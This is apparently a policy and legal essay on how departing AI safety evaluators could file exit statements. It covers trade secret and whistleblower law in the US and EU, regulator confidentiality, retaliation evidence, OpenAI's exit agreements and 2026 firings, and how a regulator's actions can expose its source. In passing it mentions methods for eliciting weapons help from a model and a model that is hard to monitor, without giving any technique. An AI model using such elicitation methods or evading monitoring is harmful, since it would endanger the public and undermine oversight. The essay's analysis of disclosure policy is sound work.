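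AI developers have a lot of information that meets these definitions. Maienza points out in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that their advantage often lies in how they train their systems rather than in the source code, so they increasingly rely on trade secrets to protect it.

Neither definition covers information merely because it is embarrassing. As a rough test, information may well be a trade secret if a rival could use it to build a better or cheaper model. It probably isn't one if its main effect would be to make customers trust the company less. News that a company tested a model for three days, for example, wouldn't help a rival build anything. Some facts are both embarrassing and useful to rivals, such as the failure of an expensive training method, because rivals would learn not to try it.

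Companies can argue for a wider reading in Europe. The Directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if disclosing it is likely to harm the holder's "business or financial interests," and news of a rushed test could do that. But the same passage requires a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and a company would struggle to show one in hiding that it had skipped legally required tests.

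Dangerous technical detail is a separate category from trade secrets because the danger does not depend on who owns the information. A trick for getting weapons advice out of a model might be worthless to competitors, and publishing it would be just as dangerous if the company consented. LawAI warns that a whistleblower law protecting every disclosure about frontier models could help bad actors copy dangerous capabilities. It would also let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the people who know them.

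### The American immunity for confidential reports

An employee who reveals a trade secret she had a duty to keep can be sued. Stealing one is also a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, but the prosecutor must prove, among other things, that she intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. An evaluator who writes to a regulator in good faith therefore has much more reason to worry about a lawsuit than about prosecution.

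The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her some protection. Its immunity is now section 1833(b) of title 18, printed with the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023). She is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that she makes:

1. in confidence;
2. to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer; and
3. solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

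The immunity also covers documents she files in court under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliating against her over the report, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar restrictions. Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees.

No equivalent immunity covers statements to the public. An essay or a post on X is not a disclosure in confidence, and neither is a statement that an authority will publish on receipt. A law that required departing staff to put everything in a public filing would therefore expose them to lawsuits over any trade secrets they included, unless it provided its own immunity.

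The third condition can be hard to meet even in a confidential report. The evaluator must suspect that her company broke the law, though she does not have to prove it. If the three-day test broke a promise in the company's published framework, she could send the California Attorney General the full technical details. If she had to rely on SB 53's danger ground, which requires no violation, the federal immunity would not clearly cover the trade secrets in her report. If the company sued her over those secrets, she could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but a state employment law is an uncertain defense to a federal trade secret claim. Her safest course would be to describe the danger and leave out the method.

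The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would narrow this gap. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the Act would protect confidential reports of serious dangers even when no law was broken, as well as reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. But the Act mainly protects against retaliation, so Congress would do better to extend section 1833(b) explicitly.

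A compulsory exit statement would need such an amendment even more. Someone who files because the law requires it, and who may have no complaint, is not disclosing anything "solely" to report a suspected violation.

The immunity covers claims under trade secret law but not every claim under a confidentiality agreement, and it does not excuse an employee for breaking into files. It covers only reports to American officials, so it would not help a Californian who sent her testing method to the EU's AI Office.

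Employers must mention either the immunity or a policy on reporting suspected violations in any contract that governs an employee's use of confidential information. A company that mentions neither cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from that employee in a trade secret case. Staff who have never heard of a whistleblower channel may therefore find one mentioned in their contracts.

### The wider European exceptions

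European law allows some trade secrets to become public. Under Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive, a court must dismiss a company's claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Abazi (2016) writes that the European Commission paid little attention to whistleblowers in its original proposal, and that the European Parliament pushed for stronger exceptions.

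Article 21(7) of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive provides a second defense. A report or public disclosure that contains trade secrets is lawful if the person meets the Directive's conditions, including having reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. A person who goes public must also satisfy one of the Article 15 conditions, such as an authority's failure to act.

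| | US section 1833(b) | EU Article 5(b) | EU Article 21(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted recipients | US officials, lawyers, courts under seal | No limit in the text | Employer, authority, or the public if Article 15 allows |
| Subject | Suspected violation of law | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | Breach of EU law in a covered area |
| Main extra condition | In confidence, and solely to report or investigate | Purpose of protecting the general public interest | Reasonable belief that disclosure was necessary |
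| Claims it defeats | Trade secret claims | Trade secret claims | Also claims for defamation, breach of secrecy and others |

Suppose two evaluators, one in Paris and one in San Francisco, each publish a page from an internal test plan to prove which tests their company dropped. The page shows how the company designs its tests, so it probably contains a trade secret. The evaluator in Paris could defend herself by showing that she acted in the public interest to reveal wrongdoing. To defeat a claim for breach of contract as well, she would have to meet the stricter conditions of the Whistleblower Directive. The evaluator in San Francisco would have no immunity under section 1833(b), however serious the wrongdoing.

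The Trade Secrets Directive's preamble supports disclosure only to the extent that it reveals directly relevant misconduct, so the Parisian's defense would be weaker if the page also explained how to get weapons advice out of the model.

### Whether an authority can keep the statement confidential

Journalists, campaigners and rival companies can ask a regulator for a copy of a statement that an employee sent in confidence. In the US, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else.

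The Supreme Court made this exemption much broader in a 6–3 decision on June 24, 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Argus Leader Media had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that courts had previously asked, at least for information that companies were required to submit, whether releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

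Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) argues that the decision made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, but that two later appeals court rulings could limit the effect. The Second Circuit (2022) pointed to a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The court read Exemption 4 as protecting commercial interests. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* notes that the harm need not be substantial.

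On this reading, embarrassment alone should not be enough to keep an exit statement secret. But companies can often point to some competitive harm. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) describes an August ruling that let the agency withhold parts of Tyson Foods' documents supporting its request for a climate-friendly beef label. Companies may also argue that they need not show harm at all because another law prohibits disclosure. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, the Trade Secrets Act bars agencies from releasing anything that Exemption 4 covers.

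These rules fit exit statements badly because they assume that a company is submitting its own information, whereas here a former employee would be submitting information about the company. The Supreme Court referred to how the "owner" treats information, but the Justice Department tells agencies to look at the submitter, so courts would have to decide whose practices and interests matter. Agencies also usually consult the submitter before releasing commercial information. If an agency consulted the developer instead, the developer would learn that someone had filed a confidential report.

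A law on exit statements should say which parts are public, because under Justice Department guidance, information generally loses its confidential status if the agency told submitters in advance that it would publish the information.

#### California's blanket exemption

California's rule is simpler. The state legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public records law, and no one has to show that releasing them would cause harm. But the exemption covers the whole report, including a harmless sentence saying that an evaluator has resigned.

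The exemption may also be too narrow for exit statements. An engineer who isn't a covered employee, or perhaps someone who had already left, might send the same facts to the same office without qualifying for it. The state's general public records rules would then apply to the statement. A new filing duty would need an exemption based on the type of document instead of the sender's job.

#### Article 78 of the AI Act

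Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include disclosures that reveal wrongdoing. It also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could probably warn the public about a dangerous model without publishing the statement that alerted it.

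Article 78 allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary." Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, applies those words to disclosure instead, arguing that the article favors companies because they can often delay enforcement merely by asserting confidentiality, while authorities may disclose information only when strictly necessary. An evaluator who volunteers a statement is not answering a request, so the limit should matter only when the AI Office asks the company for its test records.

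Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. This is sensible for source code but works less well for exit statements, because one evaluator's complaint about a shortened test might look minor until three colleagues make the same complaint over the next two years. The rules should let authorities keep the statements for several years, even if they delete the technical attachments sooner.

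### Classifying the evaluator's statement

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose sorting safety information by recipient. Under their scheme, only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company develops a model. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive information on risks and precautions. An incident report, for example, would describe the hazardous use but not the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. The scheme is for reports by companies, but the same approach works for a departing evaluator:

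| Part of the statement | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her role and departure | Publishable | No value to a rival and no help to an attacker |
| The disagreement over testing | Publishable | Possibly embarrassing, but not a trade secret |
| The results of the tests she ran | Publishable after review | Useful to customers, but may contain secrets or point to a weakness |
| The method that drew out the capability | Confidential | Dangerous, possibly a trade secret, and unnecessary for understanding the dispute |

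For her role and departure, a job title should be enough. She may have personal reasons to keep her name out of the register, but these details contain no company trade secrets.

A departing safety staff member can describe the disagreement by writing that the company planned ten days of testing and allowed three. If the company hasn't yet announced the model, she should leave out its name and launch date until the release, because they could be valuable to rivals.

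SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model, so they can hardly claim that an evaluator's equally general summary of test results is secret. A statement that the model gave meaningful help with a biological weapons task warns the public. But naming the pathogen and the safeguard that failed also shows an attacker where to start, so a reviewer should remove details like these and keep the warning.

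Another objection to disclosing results, which Kolt and colleagues raise, is that companies may test less rigorously if they have to reveal what they find. Publishing only the results would favor a company that hardly looked for problems. Also publishing how long the tests lasted would reduce that advantage.

**The method** should stay confidential even if the company has no objection to releasing it. The authority might still need to warn other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. Within government, it could restrict the method to the agencies that work on the relevant weapon. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that developers disclose dangerous capabilities to only some parts of government.

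### What to do when a company labels everything secret

If developers can object to publication, they will probably object too often. A company loses little by claiming that a damaging sentence contains a trade secret, and even a failed claim may delay publication until the press has lost interest. Suppose the evaluator's company blacks out the numbers "ten" and "three", claiming they would show rivals how quickly it prepares a launch. The claim is weak, but an official would still have to consider it.

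One remedy is to require a written reason for each redaction, as SB 53 does for the safety documents that developers publish themselves. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

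Giving a reason for each redaction takes little effort and leaves a record that an investigator can check later. But a company could label every redaction a trade secret, and SB 53 does not require anyone to approve the redactions before publication. The reasons would be more useful if the company had to explain how a rival could use the information. For example, if it redacted the length of a test on a model already on sale, it would have to explain how a rival would benefit from knowing that the test took three days.

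A second remedy is to let the regulator decide whether a company's information is confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data protection case about a credit scoring company that refused to explain its method. According to Gauci, the court held that an authority or court, not the company, must determine whether the law protects the information. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality, after which the regulator would automatically get access in a secure setting.

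Thirty days would be too slow for a public notice about a model that people are already using, and Gauci's deadline concerns access by regulators, not the public. A shorter process might give the company five business days to object and the regulator ten more to decide. The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Publication seems the better default for trade secret claims, because companies would otherwise benefit from overloading the regulator. A passage claimed to be dangerous should stay confidential until someone qualified has read it, because publishing a weapons method by mistake could kill people, a far worse harm than the money a company loses when a trade secret is published.

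If dangerous technical detail got more protection than trade secrets, companies would have a reason to call their trade secrets dangerous. Requiring them to name the kind of harm would help, since they could not easily explain how an ordinary trade secret would help a terrorist.

Penalties are the third remedy. If a company brings a manifestly unfounded trade secret case abusively or in bad faith, the Trade Secrets Directive lets courts award damages to the defendant, impose sanctions or order the decision to be publicized. But bad faith is hard to prove, and a company with a plausible but wrong argument would avoid these penalties.

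SB 53's fines might apply to some excessive redactions, because a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. Publicity may be a better deterrent. The regulator could publish how many redactions each company requested and how many the regulator rejected, which would reveal habitual overclaiming even when no single claim was outrageous.

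None of these remedies works well if the regulator has to argue over every sentence of a long statement. A short form would leave less to dispute, especially if the law barred companies from redacting answers to basic questions, such as whether the employee had objected to a release. Redactions should also expire, since some details, such as a launch date, are only worth hiding until the launch. A company that wants to keep a passage secret for another year should have to ask again.

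## What each route costs the person who leaves

Redactions protect a developer's secrets, but a departing employee who writes an exit statement still has to find another job. How much the statement harms her depends on who can read it and whether her old employer can work out that she wrote it.

Someone who has already resigned cannot lose her job for speaking. Five other costs can follow her after she leaves. US law deals with each one differently:

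| Cost | Law that helps | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lost equity | SB 53's bans on silencing contracts and retaliation; an SEC rule against impeding reports to the SEC | Neither protects a statement to the public |
| Lawsuit | Trade secret immunity for confidential reports; a California law that lets courts dismiss some suits over public speech early | She may have to pay a lawyer before she wins |
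| Poor reference | Section 1050 of California's Labor Code, which bans blocking someone's employment by misrepresentation | A lukewarm but truthful reference is legal |
| Difficulty being hired | Section 98.6 of the same code, which protects applicants who used the state's general whistleblower law | A rejected applicant rarely learns why |
| Loss of a work visa | A federal rule that gives many skilled workers up to 60 days to find a new sponsor | No extension for someone who reported a safety problem |

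A private company can also hurt a former employee without taking her shares, because it usually controls when holders may sell them. A contract can deter people from speaking even if no court would enforce it. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit over a nondisclosure agreement may silence someone who would eventually win.

The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer double back pay and legal fees, and would let whistleblowers sue in open court instead of private arbitration. But back pay is worth little to a researcher who resigned voluntarily and found a new job at the same salary. She is more likely to have lost shares or job offers. The EU's Whistleblower Directive deals with this more directly. It lists bad references and industry-wide blacklisting as forms of retaliation, and once a person shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer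 has to justify what it did.

The visa problem is mostly timing. Suppose the evaluator holds an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, and resigns on March 1. She has until about the end of April to leave the country, change her status or find an employer willing to sponsor her. A public filing within days of her resignation would appear during her job search. If she later won a retaliation case, she might already be living abroad.

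### What happens to whistleblowers

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person lost their job, quit under duress or was given significantly different responsibilities.

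The 82% figure is not a whistleblower's chance of retaliation. Employees exposed only a minority of the frauds, so the percentage describes a few dozen people at most. The sample also excludes people who stayed anonymous, who probably fared better, and may include some whose names became public only because they sued after losing their jobs. Most of the harm in the figure happens at work and can't affect someone who has already left. Many of the whistleblowers also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town, a less quoted finding that matters more for an exit statement.

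Broader samples give much lower numbers. In a 2013 survey of US workers by the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit research group, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. Most of them had reported inside the company, often about things much less serious than corporate fraud. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe studied known whistleblowers in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999). Roughly two-thirds said they had lost their job or had to retire, and a similar share said employers in their field had blacklisted them. A researcher who signs a public accusation against a frontier developer probably resembles these whistleblowers more than the average worker who reported misconduct in the 2013 survey.

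Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus studied 33 wrongfully fired whistleblowers in *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers* (1998). Those who went outside the organization suffered more extensive retaliation, but they had better evidence and more often changed what the organization did. Since everyone in the sample had lost their job, the study can't show whether reporting outside makes dismissal more likely. People also tend to go outside after an internal complaint has failed, when relations may already be hostile.

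The word "external" is also a problem because it covers both a confidential letter to a regulator and a newspaper interview, the two options a routing rule has to choose between. The evidence supports the idea that going outside the internal channel is harder on the person who does it, but it shows little about how much of the added harm comes from publicity.

There is even less evidence for AI. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of how AI developers' staff fared after speaking out. Wilson and colleagues' interviews can't show how often companies punish staff who report.

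AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives scores from the January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The index rated companies on whether they had said publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from raising safety concerns. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. These scores rate written promises, which even a high-scoring company may break.

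### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024. On May 11 he said on the online forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. The equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The press estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

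People who signed the agreement promised never to criticize OpenAI or reveal the agreement's existence. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing shares they had already earned. According to AIWI, OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed. Because people who signed could not discuss the agreement, each departing employee had to decide without knowing what others had done.

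Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on May 17. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. A memo to former staff then said that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units," whether or not they had signed. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff who had already agreed to one, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Altman apologized and said he had not known that the agreements allowed the company to take back equity. Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions.

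Kokotajlo kept his shares, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the company's retreat, which came within a day, and say the law offered him little protection. The regulatory route is harder to assess. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements illegally discouraged reports to the authorities, but it is not publicly known whether the SEC acted.

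Speaking publicly put Kokotajlo's money at risk because the exit agreement penalized criticism. An agreement that blocked confidential reports to the SEC would have been open to challenge under the SEC's rule. A researcher with a similar contract today would still take a bigger financial risk by publishing than by reporting confidentially. But if she succeeded, she might free hundreds of colleagues from the same terms, as Kokotajlo did.

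The open letter of June 2024 gives a rough idea of who felt able to take that risk. Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous.

The named signatories have mostly done well since. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda signed while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a research team there. Jacob Hilton and Kokotajlo each run a research organization. Developers evidently sometimes hire a rival's critics, so complete blacklisting is unlikely. But these people are well known, and they joined a popular campaign with famous supporters and a Harvard law professor as their lawyer. A junior evaluator who complains alone about one rushed test would not have these advantages.

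### The three dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their roles. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

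OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they published a letter on October 8, it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter," as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. The company said it encourages critical debate about safety and does not fire people for raising concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, which is some evidence against the theory that it wanted to end such work. It has not published details of the alleged misconduct.

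The researchers describe three separate conversations. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never completed the request. Balesni said he was dismissed for talking too much to outside safety organizations. The researchers' letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

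All three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about how hard it is to monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR and other auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments.

Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher (summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved app but said this was not the only reason for the firings.

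The two accounts are partly compatible. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job even if one of his messages broke a rule about what he could share. Disappearing messages could be a sign of concealment or just a habit among people who care about privacy. To settle the question, someone would need to compare the messages with the company's written policies and with what managers had authorized, which readers of the public statements can't do.

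In 2024 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the main official reason for his firing was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was why it fired him instead of warning him, an account that the commentary *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* examines.

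The 2026 dismissals point to a gap in legal protection, whoever was right. SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among its protected recipients. According to Bullock and Arnold, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover disclosures to watchdog groups either. An employee who discusses a danger with an evaluator her company hired must therefore rely on the company's permission. A law could fix this by adding contracted evaluators to the list of protected recipients, at least for the subject of the contract.

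Advice to file before the last day is also useless to someone in Korbak's position. He said the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. A right to file has to last for some months after departure, because otherwise a company can end it by dismissing the employee without warning.

Confidential routing might also have hurt the three with future employers. Newspapers had already published OpenAI's allegation, and a confidential report to an authority would not have answered it publicly. A law that steers employees toward confidential reports should let them reply publicly if the company speaks publicly first.

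### How a regulator's question reveals its source

Even when nobody goes public, an authority can expose its source by acting on what it learned. EU law requires authorities to protect the identity of a person who reports, but if that person worked on a team of five, there are very few people to suspect.

Suppose the evaluator whose company cut her testing to three days was one of five people who ran the tests. She resigns, and two weeks later a regulator asks the company why it shortened them. Her former manager thinks there was a 40% chance that she would write to a regulator, and a 2% chance for each of the four colleagues who stayed. She accounts for 0.40 of the 0.48 expected reports, so he should be about 83% sure that the report came from her. If the regulator mentions a meeting that only she and one colleague attended, he should be about 95% sure.

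The regulator could wait. If two more members of the team leave over the next six months, and the manager thinks each is equally likely to have reported, the probability that she was the source falls to about 32%. But by then customers will have been using the model for half a year.

Staff who leave without reporting anything can also be harmed. If guesses about who wrote a report are right 83% of the time, roughly one in six is wrong, and the person blamed may have resigned to look after a parent while a colleague wrote the report. A confidential channel that people use only occasionally therefore puts everyone who leaves around the time of a report under suspicion.

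### Acting without a report

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2019) model an authority, a potential wrongdoer and a witness. The wrongdoer can't see whether the witness reported, but can see whether the authority intervenes, and threatens to punish the witness if it does. The more closely the authority's actions follow the reports it gets, the easier this threat is to use, so an authority that acts only on reports may receive none. It does better if it sometimes intervenes without a report.

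Suppose an inspection would cost a developer $10 million in fines and delays because it would uncover the shortened test. Punishing the evaluator would cost the developer another $10 million in legal fees, bad publicity and staff who quit in disgust. The regulator inspects 60% of reported launches. The developer's threat to punish the evaluator is frightening enough to keep the evaluator quiet.

If the regulator inspects only after a report, threatening the departing employee costs the developer nothing. She stays silent, so no inspector comes and the developer never has to carry out the threat. Its risk of inspection falls from 60% to zero, which saves it $6 million on average.

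If the regulator also inspects some launches that nobody reported, an inspector may arrive even though the evaluator kept quiet. The developer can't tell whether she reported the launch, so it has to either punish her without knowing or accept that its next threat won't be believed.

| Chance of inspection without a report | Average saving from her silence | Average cost of keeping the threat credible | Is the threat worth making? |
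|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6 million | $0 | Yes |
| 10% | $5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| 30% | $3 million | $3 million | Break-even |
| 40% | $2 million | $4 million | No |

When the rate of unprompted inspections is above 30%, a developer that cares only about money leaves the evaluator alone, and she can report. If the regulator inspected after every report instead of 60% of them, it would have to do more unprompted inspections, because the break-even rate would rise to 50%.

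Laws against retaliation reduce this burden. If punishing the evaluator cost the developer $30 million instead of $10 million, the break-even point would fall from 30% to 15%. Unprompted inspections and penalties for retaliation can therefore partly replace each other, so a regulator with few inspectors could rely more on penalties.

Random inspections also give the source some deniability. Suppose insiders report 20 of 100 launches, and the regulator inspects 60% of the reported launches and 40% of the others. It then inspects 12 reported launches and 32 unreported ones, so the chance that an inspected launch was reported is only 27%. That chance would be 100% if the regulator acted on reports alone. Adding random inspections raises the total from 12 to 44, although the additional 32 may also uncover problems.

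The regulator also leaves eight reported launches alone, which is hard to defend if one of the reports describes an imminent danger. In that case it should act at once, and warn the source first if it can. It also has to choose the other launches at random, because managers will soon notice if it picks a company two weeks after every resignation.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, tested a related method in phone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. In one version, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint could not prove that the worker had complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from a base of 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%. Removing the name of the worker's team from the answers made no significant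 difference.

The last result suggests that an authority may need to do more than delete a source's name and department to protect her. But the experiment surveyed garment workers, who are in a very different position from researchers describing a particular launch, and it measured how much people reported, not whether managers punished them less. A false complaint in an exit statement would also have to be plausible, which makes it harder to generate automatically than a yes-or-no answer.

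None of this can help someone who signs a public statement, because her former employer can read her name and doesn't have to guess who she is from the regulator's behavior.

### Whether a duty to file removes the stigma

Supporters of a compulsory exit statement can argue that it protects the people who make one. When filing is voluntary, it marks someone out as a critic. If all departing safety staff have to file, a recruiter learns nothing from the fact that a candidate did.

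The argument for making statements compulsory is strong on the confidential route. A company could ask a departing employee at her exit interview whether she has written to the authorities. Under a voluntary system, answering yes would reveal that she had chosen to report, and refusing to answer would look suspicious. If statements are compulsory, she can say yes and explain that the law requires it. Compulsion also helps someone who is leaving only to care for a sick parent, because managers no longer have a reason to treat her departure as an unusual opportunity to complain.

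The duty to file doesn't stop the regulator's questions from identifying a leaver, though. If 20 people leave in a year and all 20 file, but the regulator then asks about the one test that the evaluator ran, her manager will still suspect her. A leaver therefore also needs the regulator to carry out random inspections, so that a question prompted by her report could pass for a routine one.

The argument that a duty to file reduces stigma is much weaker on the public route, because the stigma then attaches to the answer instead of the filing, and anyone can see who wrote "yes." The duty also means that departing staff can no longer protect themselves by staying silent.

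Part of the argument still holds, however. A recruiter can infer from a voluntary essay that the writer was willing to embarrass her employer, but might infer from a compulsory "yes" only that she was unwilling to lie to the government. Nobody has to go first, either, if everyone who leaves must answer. It seems that everyone before Kokotajlo signed OpenAI's exit agreement and kept quiet about it. If four people had to answer on the same form in the same spring, each would be less conspicuous.

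The main objection to a duty to speak is that some people want to leave quietly. They might be exhausted, still friends with the team, or doubtful of their own judgment. Others may be afraid of what they would have to admit. For example, an evaluator who signed off on a test she knew was inadequate could incriminate herself by explaining why she left.

The objection has legal weight in the US. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment includes a right not to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this compelled them to take positions on controversial subjects. Answering "Did safety concerns play a part in your departure?" similarly involves giving an opinion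 as well as a fact. But governments routinely require people to give them information, on tax forms and as witnesses. A short, factual, confidential report to an authority would probably survive a challenge more easily than a compulsory public declaration, and questions such as "Did you ask for tests that did not take place?" would be safer than a question about motives.

A legislature could avoid much of the problem by requiring the developer to report every departure, as British firms do when a senior manager leaves. The departing employee would be invited to add a statement. This would give up some protection, because adding a statement would again be a choice, but the company need not find out what she chose if her reply went directly to the authority.

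Another option is to keep the duty but let people answer "prefer not to say." A departing employee who gave that answer in a confidential report would risk almost nothing. The regulator might phone her privately, and she could decline the call. In a public filing, her answer would appear next to her job title, where prospective employers could read it.

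## Whether the regulator can act on what it receives

Reporting in confidence protects a departing employee's career partly because fewer people see the statement. Customers, journalists and legislators can't act on a statement they never see, so the regulator has to. Its staff must receive the report, decide how urgent it is, check whether it is true, use a legal power if it is, and tell the person who sent it what happened. A failure at any of these steps looks the same to outsiders, who see no action, but each kind of failure leaves a different trace in the regulator's files.

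### Three warnings

Official inquiries and court cases have opened those files, at least partly, in three well-known cases.

Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, ran a huge Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general, reports that the agency received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008. The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations in response to such warnings, but none found the fraud.

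London Capital and Finance (LCF) was a British firm that sold bonds to the public, supposedly to fund loans to businesses. By December 2018, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) stepped in, 11,625 people had invested more than £237 million. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal court judge who investigated the FCA's conduct, found that one person had phoned the regulator at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns.

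The Californian company Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood. In September 2015, Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee there, wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. Inspectors arrived the same month. On July 7, 2016, CMS imposed severe sanctions, according to The Dark Report (2016), a trade newsletter.

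### How warnings get lost before anyone checks them

In the first of the 15 calls about LCF, the caller said that the firm claimed to have lent millions but seemed to have £8 in the bank, and that it might be a "pyramid scam." The FCA's call center referred the case to colleagues as a question about LCF's permissions and website, without mentioning the suspected scam. Seven weeks later, the team that polices financial advertising told LCF in writing that its website's risk warnings were too faint and its mention of FCA authorization was too prominent. LCF took the mention out of bold type and made some other changes, and the team closed its file.

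An error like this shows up when someone compares what the person said with what the official wrote down. The FCA's January 2020 review was unlikely to find it, because reviewers started with the call notes and listened to a recording only if the notes were thin or worrying. A written exit statement is harder to record wrongly than a phone call, but an official could still log the evaluator's complaint about her three days of testing as "dispute over launch schedule," and most colleagues would then see only those words.

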